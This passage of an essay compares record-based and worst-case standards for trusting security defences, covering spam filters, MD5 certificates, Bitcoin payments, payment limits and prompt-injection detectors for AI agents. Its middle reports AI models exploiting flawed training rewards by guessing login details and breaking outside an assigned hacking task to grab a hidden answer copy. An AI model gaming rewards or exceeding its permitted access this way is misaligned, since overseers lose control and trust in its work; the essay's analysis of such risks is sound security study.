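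The trifecta in his title is access to private data, exposure to material from strangers and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak the data, and removing any one prevents that leak even if the attack goes unrecognised. But he concedes that CaMeL and similar designs don't help the people who use agents, since only an application's developers can build them in. All users can do is avoid giving one agent all three, which is hard if they want it to manage their email.

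Developers have deployed layers of imperfect protection. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its browser agent with a newly trained model and stronger surrounding safeguards after its own testing uncovered a new class of attacks. The company also acknowledged that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, and it kept the product on sale.

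The best argument for detectors is economic. By Florêncio and Herley's reasoning, a defence that stops 99% of attempts may leave attackers too little profit to bother, particularly if failed attempts alert the defenders. David C recommends logging an agent's failed actions because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. Layers of defence also help if they fail independently, like the lock and alarm in Hoepman's house.

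Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat its two layers independently, because one inspects what comes in and the other what goes out. In the browsing test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without the safeguards and none with both layers on, which is consistent with this claim. But the attacks in that test came from work on an older model and could not adapt to the new defences. In the harder coding test, the attacker had trained on the scenarios. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but with repeated attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

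Willison's standard is too strict for an agent that looks up recipes, but it is right for one that can read a company's confidential files and send them anywhere, because one successful attack may be enough and the attacker can practise on a private copy. Most products now on sale fall between these two, and the percentages for them are hard to use without knowing how much harm a successful attack would do. Anthropic's staff checked the successful attacks in the browsing test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, which is at least as informative as the 2.64%.

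### Does training an AI have an adversary?

People also disagree about whether AI developers should think like security engineers. Yudkowsky believes they need security mindset, the habit of distrusting their own assumptions, to make sure a system has the goals they intended. Critics such as Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a long reply to him in 2023, think intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to this work.

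One of their reasons is that neural networks are much less fragile than ordinary programs. Changing a single bit of a program can crash it, but a network usually still works after losing some of its connections, and developers can double its size and expect it to improve. The critics' more important reason is that no adversary chooses the inputs, just as nobody arranged South Korea's bars to defeat a route planner. People search for the one request that will break a website, whereas developers choose a model's training data to help it learn. The improbable failures that Bellovin warned about might therefore stay improbable.

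Some critics add that people should not believe a predicted failure until someone has demonstrated it. Researchers become famous for warnings that come true, and people forget the rest, so a field that rewards warnings will accumulate too many. Herley similarly complains that no evidence can show a security measure to be unnecessary.

The usual reply is that a search for weak points doesn't need a malicious person. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the scoring has a mistake that the model can exploit, training tends to find it. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which some computer-use exercises in Fable 5.1's training accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and related behaviour then appeared in other exercises that were not part of the training. The company removed the faulty exercises from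 later training runs.

A capable model may also look for gaps while it works, without an outsider telling it to. In another test in its system card, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and hid a second copy of the answer in the equipment that ran the test. Models could take that copy only by breaking into something outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attempt to reach it 55.4% of the time, though no outsider had told it to.

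Critics can fairly cite the fact that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the hidden copy, although OpenAI says it built no training exercises to imitate this test and had only penalised cheating more generally. Ordinary engineering seems to have solved the problem after somebody demonstrated it. OpenAI cautions, however, that a test with two planted targets gives limited evidence about other situations.

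The critics are right that training differs from defending a website. Training favours whatever raises the score, rather than whatever causes the most harm, and developers can inspect the results and start again. But developers can't treat bad inputs as rare accidents where training or the model itself is searching for a way round a rule. Some inputs also come from strangers, because Anthropic's training data include public web pages, which anyone can publish.

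## What each standard permits a practitioner to deploy

An engineer choosing a defence rarely has both a security proof and a long record to go on. In the eight cases, how much a good record was worth depended mainly on five conditions:

| Defence | Does an adversary choose the input? | Does attacking pay? | How large is one failure, and can anyone undo it? | Does anyone see failures? | Does repair outrun attack? |
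|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planners | No | No attacker | A slightly longer trip | Yes, by comparison with a lower bound | Rarely needed |
| Hash tables without a secret seed | Yes, on web servers | Little money in it, but useful for sabotage | A stalled server, which recovers | Yes, once somebody attacks | No, most languages waited eight years |
| Gmail's spam filter | Yes | Only in bulk | Small for an advert, large for payment fraud | Mostly, through users' reports | Usually |
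| Weak passwords | Yes | Seldom, on average | Large for the victim, though banks reverse most transfers | Usually | Depends more on the bank than the user |
| Fake-account detection | Yes | On large networks | Usually small, and staff can remove the account | Only the less convincing fakes | Usually, where there are paid staff |
| Unconfirmed Bitcoin payments | Yes | Yes, above small sums | The price of one order, gone for good | Usually, when a payment fails to confirm | No, miners set the policy |
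| Cryptography (MD5 certificates) | Yes | For valuable targets | Very large, and stolen secrets stay stolen | Often not | No, authorities switched too late |
| Prompt-injection detectors | Yes | Increasingly | From trivial to a leak that nobody can undo | Often not | Too early to tell |

The first condition does little to separate the defences that lasted from those that failed, because attackers choose the input in seven of the eight cases, including Gmail's filter. Defences are better protected when attacking them isn't profitable, but that can change without warning. Hash tables without a secret seed did little harm that anyone knows of for eight years, apparently because hardly anyone attacked them. Then Klink and Wälde showed that one web form could occupy a server for hours.

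In most of the defences that lasted under attack, losses were small, failures were visible, and the operator could make repairs alone. Gmail meets all three conditions for bulk spam. MD5 certificates met none of them, because one forgery could let its owner impersonate any secure website, Flame's makers had a forged certificate for about two years before anyone found it, and certificate authorities were slow to switch to another hash function. Bitrefill kept its losses small and could see them, but it couldn't stop miners from changing their policy. It gave up the defence in 2023, apparently before the change had cost it much.

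Some cases fit this pattern badly. Route planning has no attacker, so most of its row is irrelevant to security. The cipher AES has lasted because no known attack is close to practical, even though breaking it would be enormously profitable, the victims might never notice, and nobody could undo the damage. The other conditions matter most when a practical attack exists. Weak passwords fit badly because the bank's fraud detection provides much of the protection. Eight cases are too few to test the pattern, so the columns are more useful as questions to ask about a new defence than as a score to add up.

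### What a clean record proves

Suppose a defence has come through 10,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt beats it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)^10,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The medical paper *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the general formula, which for n trials gives

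p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a defence has no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.02995%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, which gives 0.03%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) If the true failure rate were above 0.03%, 10,000 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

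The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. A new filter with 100 clean trials has a bound of 3%, and an old one with 10,000 has a bound of 0.03%. The gap reflects only how much each has been tested, so it doesn't show that the old filter is 100 times better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that relying on such bounds out of caution can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. They write that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and recommend combining the record with whatever else is known.

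Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a mail service would notice only half of its filter's failures, seeing none in 10,000 attempts puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.06% instead of 0.03%. If it would notice none of them, the 10,000 attempts give no useful bound.

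The attempts also have to be independent. If 10,000 blocked messages came from 50 spammers, each repeating one trick, they are closer to 50 trials than to 10,000. The bound is then about 6%, 200 times as high.

Finally, the probability has to stay constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes in stating the rule. Attackers break this condition when they change method, so n starts again at zero for each new method. Years of safe signing with MD5 gave no bound on the risk once researchers had learned to make collisions.

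Even on generous assumptions, Bitrefill has slightly too little data to prove Kotliar's claim that fewer than one payment in a million was successfully reversed. The company accepted about 70% of its ordinary Bitcoin payments without waiting, so at 2,000 payments a day for all eight years, it would have accepted about 4.1 million this way. With one known fraud, the upper bound on the reversal rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, or 1.2 in a million. But a shop that would otherwise take cards, with reversals of up to 5%, needs much less proof.

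### Claims that no evidence can refute

The rule of three puts an upper bound on a failure rate under stated conditions. People usually ask whether a defence is secure, and the rule can't answer that, because an attack could still succeed later, however long the defence has held. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a thief will guess it one day.

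Security proofs have a similar problem, because they begin with assumptions about what attackers can and can't do. If a proof assumes that nobody can factor a large number and somebody does, the attack exposes the mistake. But no observation will reveal that a proof was wrong to assume attackers could read the password file, so people will keep using a protection they don't need.

These unneeded protections add up. A different password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one site from affecting the others, and experts often make this a rule for everyone. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising 1,362 digits of π. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and the rest record which password belongs to which account.

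Herley thinks wasted effort matters less when it happens only once. An unnecessary proof might take its authors a few months, whereas an unnecessary password rule takes up every user's time for as long as it is in force. This is a good reason to apply the worst-case standard more freely to software than to people's habits.

He proposes stating in advance what would count as evidence against a measure. "Phone checks make the service safer" is too vague to test. A service could instead test a claim such as "if we stop checking phones for a random tenth of new users, at least 20% more of their accounts will prove to be fake within three months".

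Some useful measures would fail a test like this. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Rare attacks are also hard to measure. If one user in a million falls victim each year, Herley says, a test would probably have to follow millions of people for several years. A test that finds no effect is therefore not always a reason to drop a measure. But the measure's advocates should be able to name the conditions under which it would make a difference, and "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to count.

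### When it makes sense to wait

Defenders who can't rank every possible threat in advance may do better to wait and see which attacks happen. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore (2010) modelled this choice. In their model, a company has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which it can block by buying a particular defence. The attacker always uses the cheapest attack still open, and only if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the company $25,000.

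The company expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on, but the true costs may differ. It can either buy all its defences at the start or buy some and add others after attacks. These are the best choices for each level of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | All at the start: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Adding later: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack |
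|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the company blocks 11 attacks and can ignore the twelfth, which would cost $26,000 to carry out. With moderate uncertainty, waiting lets more attacks through but wastes less money, so the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. With high uncertainty, a company that had to buy all its defences at the start would buy none, but the chance to add more later makes it worth buying some now.

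When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as they had expected. Thieves then withdrew money from cash machines abroad that lacked the new protection, and fraud that didn't require the physical card, such as online fraud, rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks responded by giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

The model includes only the company's own losses. Böhme and Moore point out that a policy that suits the company may harm other people. For example, a company may save money by waiting to see whether criminals hijack its computers, while the hijacked computers send spam to everyone else.

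Waiting for attacks before responding can also do well under worst-case assumptions. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) assumes that the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy, and does not assume that the attacker is rational. In one example, an attacker can rob a web server and then use it to reach a more valuable database. Splitting the security budget equally between the two limits the attacker's return to $1 for every dollar the attacker spends. The return is $5 if the defender spends the whole budget on the web server, and if it all goes to the database, the attacker can rob the web server for nothing.

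A defender who doesn't know this layout can learn it from the attacks by gradually moving money towards the routes that attackers use. Barth and colleagues proved that, over enough rounds, the attacker's return gets as close as you like to what it would be against the best fixed defence. Reducing the gap from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many rounds. Moving the whole budget to wherever the last attack came from works much less well.

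The proof requires that the defender can see attacks, move money freely and survive every attack. Gmail's team roughly met these conditions for bulk spam. The owners of MD5 certificates didn't, because they might not have seen a forgery, and a single one could do enormous damage.

### Deploying on the record

The observed-outcome standard permits an engineer to use a defence that somebody is known to be able to beat, as Gmail, Renren and Bitrefill all did. The cases suggest these conditions:

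- People with something to gain have been trying to beat it, in circumstances like those it will face next.
- Somebody would notice most failures soon enough to act.
- The operator can afford the largest plausible loss as well as the average one, and will compensate anyone else who bears it.
- The operator can change the defence or switch it off without waiting for other people.
- The record includes false positives and any harm that the defence has moved elsewhere.

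This standard forbids relying on a defence that has no relevant record, which seriously restricts anything new. An AI agent with access to a company's confidential files fails several of the conditions if its only protection is a detector, since a leak may leave no sign and nobody can undo it.

A good record at low stakes also doesn't transfer to higher stakes. Accepting unconfirmed payments worked for gift cards with limits on the amount but failed at the Canadian kiosks, which paid out cash. Protos quotes Todd comparing the kiosks to a shop that sells valuable goods through an "honesty box" instead of hiring cashiers.

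The most common misuse of observed results is to cite a record from a time when nobody was attacking, as Python's developers did with hash tables in 2003. Another is to count only the losses the operator pays. British banks that refused to refund victims of cash-machine fraud could have concluded from their own accounts that their systems were safer than they were.

### Deploying on a guarantee

The worst-case standard permits an engineer to deploy a defence with no track record if its guarantee covers the harm that matters. Before anyone had tested CaMeL in practice, a company could use it to stop injected instructions from sending files to strangers, provided the company wrote suitable policies and the software enforced them. The company wouldn't have to guess how many attackers it faced or how clever they were.

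The worst-case standard forbids relying on attackers' ignorance or lack of interest. Applied strictly, it would forbid every spam filter, but engineers can still apply it to what happens after a filter fails. For example, a company that can't guarantee its filter will catch every fraudulent invoice can require a second person to approve any payment above $10,000.

People misuse this standard when they treat a proof about a model as a proof about a product. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that programs could not read each other's secrets in forbidden ways. About four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from differences in how long a processor takes. The proof had not considered timing, so despite this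 strong evidence, it was wrong to conclude that no program could steal a secret on a real computer.

A threat model can also be too convenient, like the fixed set of attacks used for Sabre, or too demanding. If it always assumes an attacker as capable as Mossad, no affordable defence passes, and practitioners can't use the standard to choose between defences.

Marcel Böhme recommends treating every security method as provisional. Researchers should look for an attack that gets past it, repair both the product and the method that missed the attack, and start again. After Spectre, for instance, the people verifying seL4 would need to include timing in their proofs. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net, which is useful even though some fish will always slip through.

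### Judgement behind a hard limit

An engineer can use both standards by letting a heuristic make each decision and putting a fixed limit on what its mistakes can cost. Contactless cards in Britain worked this way. Customers could spend up to £100 per tap without a PIN. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), they had to enter the PIN after either £300 in total or five payments in a row. Even if a bank's fraud detection missed a stolen card, the thief could spend at most £300 under the first rule and £500 under the second.

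On 19 March 2026 Britain replaced these limits with the banks' own judgement of which payments are low-risk. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a bank can consider a customer's location and usual spending, and should monitor its overall fraud rate for a significant rise. It can still set limits, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects most banks to keep the existing ones for the foreseeable future. A bank that removes them gives up a guaranteed limit and relies on its fraud record instead. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* notes that customers must still get their money back after unauthorised fraud, so a bank that judges badly will bear the cost.

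European rules let payment companies with lower fraud rates skip the extra identity check on larger online card payments. According to the European Banking Authority, a company can skip the check on low-risk payments of up to €100 if fraud is no more than 0.13% of its online card payments, and on those of up to €250 if fraud is no more than 0.06%. The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* requires the company to measure fraud by value over 90 days and have the figures audited. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the company must stop using the exemption for payments in that range until its rate has been within the limit for one quarter. Mondaq reports that the European Union's new payment rules keep this kind of exemption, and Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect compliance to become compulsory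 in the first half of 2028.

Two quarters is a reasonable time to respond to a gradual decline, but much too long for a sudden attack. According to the dates reported by CTV News, the thieves at the Canadian kiosks made all 112 withdrawals in 11 days. If the kiosks had stopped paying out automatically after C$10,000 of cancelled payments, and the thefts had happened one at a time, the thieves would have made about six withdrawals.

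### A shop's decision

An imaginary shop takes $4 million a month in instant payments and loses 0.05% of it, or $2,000, to fraud. Making everyone wait for confirmation would prevent the fraud, but the shop would lose $12,000 a month in profit from customers who left. It is therefore $10,000 a month better off with instant payments, which remain worthwhile until fraud reaches $12,000 a month, or 0.3% of sales.

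On this record, instant payment is worth keeping, because fraud could grow almost sixfold before the shop lost money by it. But if customers can order up to $2,000 of goods at a time and the shop takes an hour to find out that a payment has failed, an attacker could run a program that places one fraudulent $2,000 order a minute for eight hours overnight. The shop would lose 480 orders worth $960,000, as much as it gains from instant payment in eight years.

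The shop could allow instant payment only for orders of up to $200. The same attack would then cost the shop $96,000. If larger orders make up a fifth of sales, and profit and fraud are spread evenly across sales, making those customers wait reduces the monthly gain from $10,000 to $8,000.

A cap also makes a clean record more informative. Suppose the shop had taken 10,000 instant payments averaging $100, with no fraud. By the rule of three, the true fraud rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 orders. Three fraudulent orders of $2,000 would come to 0.6% of the $1 million taken, twice the rate at which instant payment stops being worthwhile. With a $200 cap, three fraudulent orders would come to at most 0.06%.

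Next, the shop adds an automatic cut-off that makes everyone wait for confirmation once the day's known losses reach $1,000. Normal fraud is now about $53 a day, so it should rarely trigger the cut-off. In the overnight attack, the shop learns of the fifth failed payment after 64 minutes, when the program has placed 65 orders and the loss is $13,000.

An attacker who knew about the cut-off would work faster. At ten orders a minute, the program could take about $120,000 of goods before the first payment failed. The shop therefore also needs to limit the total value of goods it hands over against unconfirmed payments. Instant sales now average about $4,400 an hour, so a limit of $20,000 leaves room for busy periods. Just before the cut-off, known losses are below $1,000 and unconfirmed payments are at most $20,000, so even the fastest attack must cost the shop less than $21,000.

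A patient attacker could instead steal $900 a day, which would never trigger the daily cut-off but would cost the shop $27,000 a month. A second cut-off, at $6,000 over any 30 days, prevents this. The worst attack would then be a slow one followed by a very fast one, and would cost just under $26,000. The shop gains that much from instant payment in a little over three ordinary months.

This limit holds no matter how poor the shop's fraud checks are or how many people attack it, but only if confirmed payments are final. Card customers can dispute a payment weeks later, so a card shop's unconfirmed total would include weeks of sales and pass $20,000 within hours. Such a shop would have to accept a much higher limit or rely more on its record.

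A rival could trigger the cut-off deliberately, which would cost the shop about $320 in profit for each day that instant payment stayed off, though customers could still buy by waiting. Before turning instant payment back on, staff need to find out how the thieves succeeded, or the next attack could cost as much again. They should also test the cut-off from time to time by triggering it, because a broken one would look normal until an attack. Engineers took two years to notice a similar hidden fault, the fixed hash seed in Node.js.
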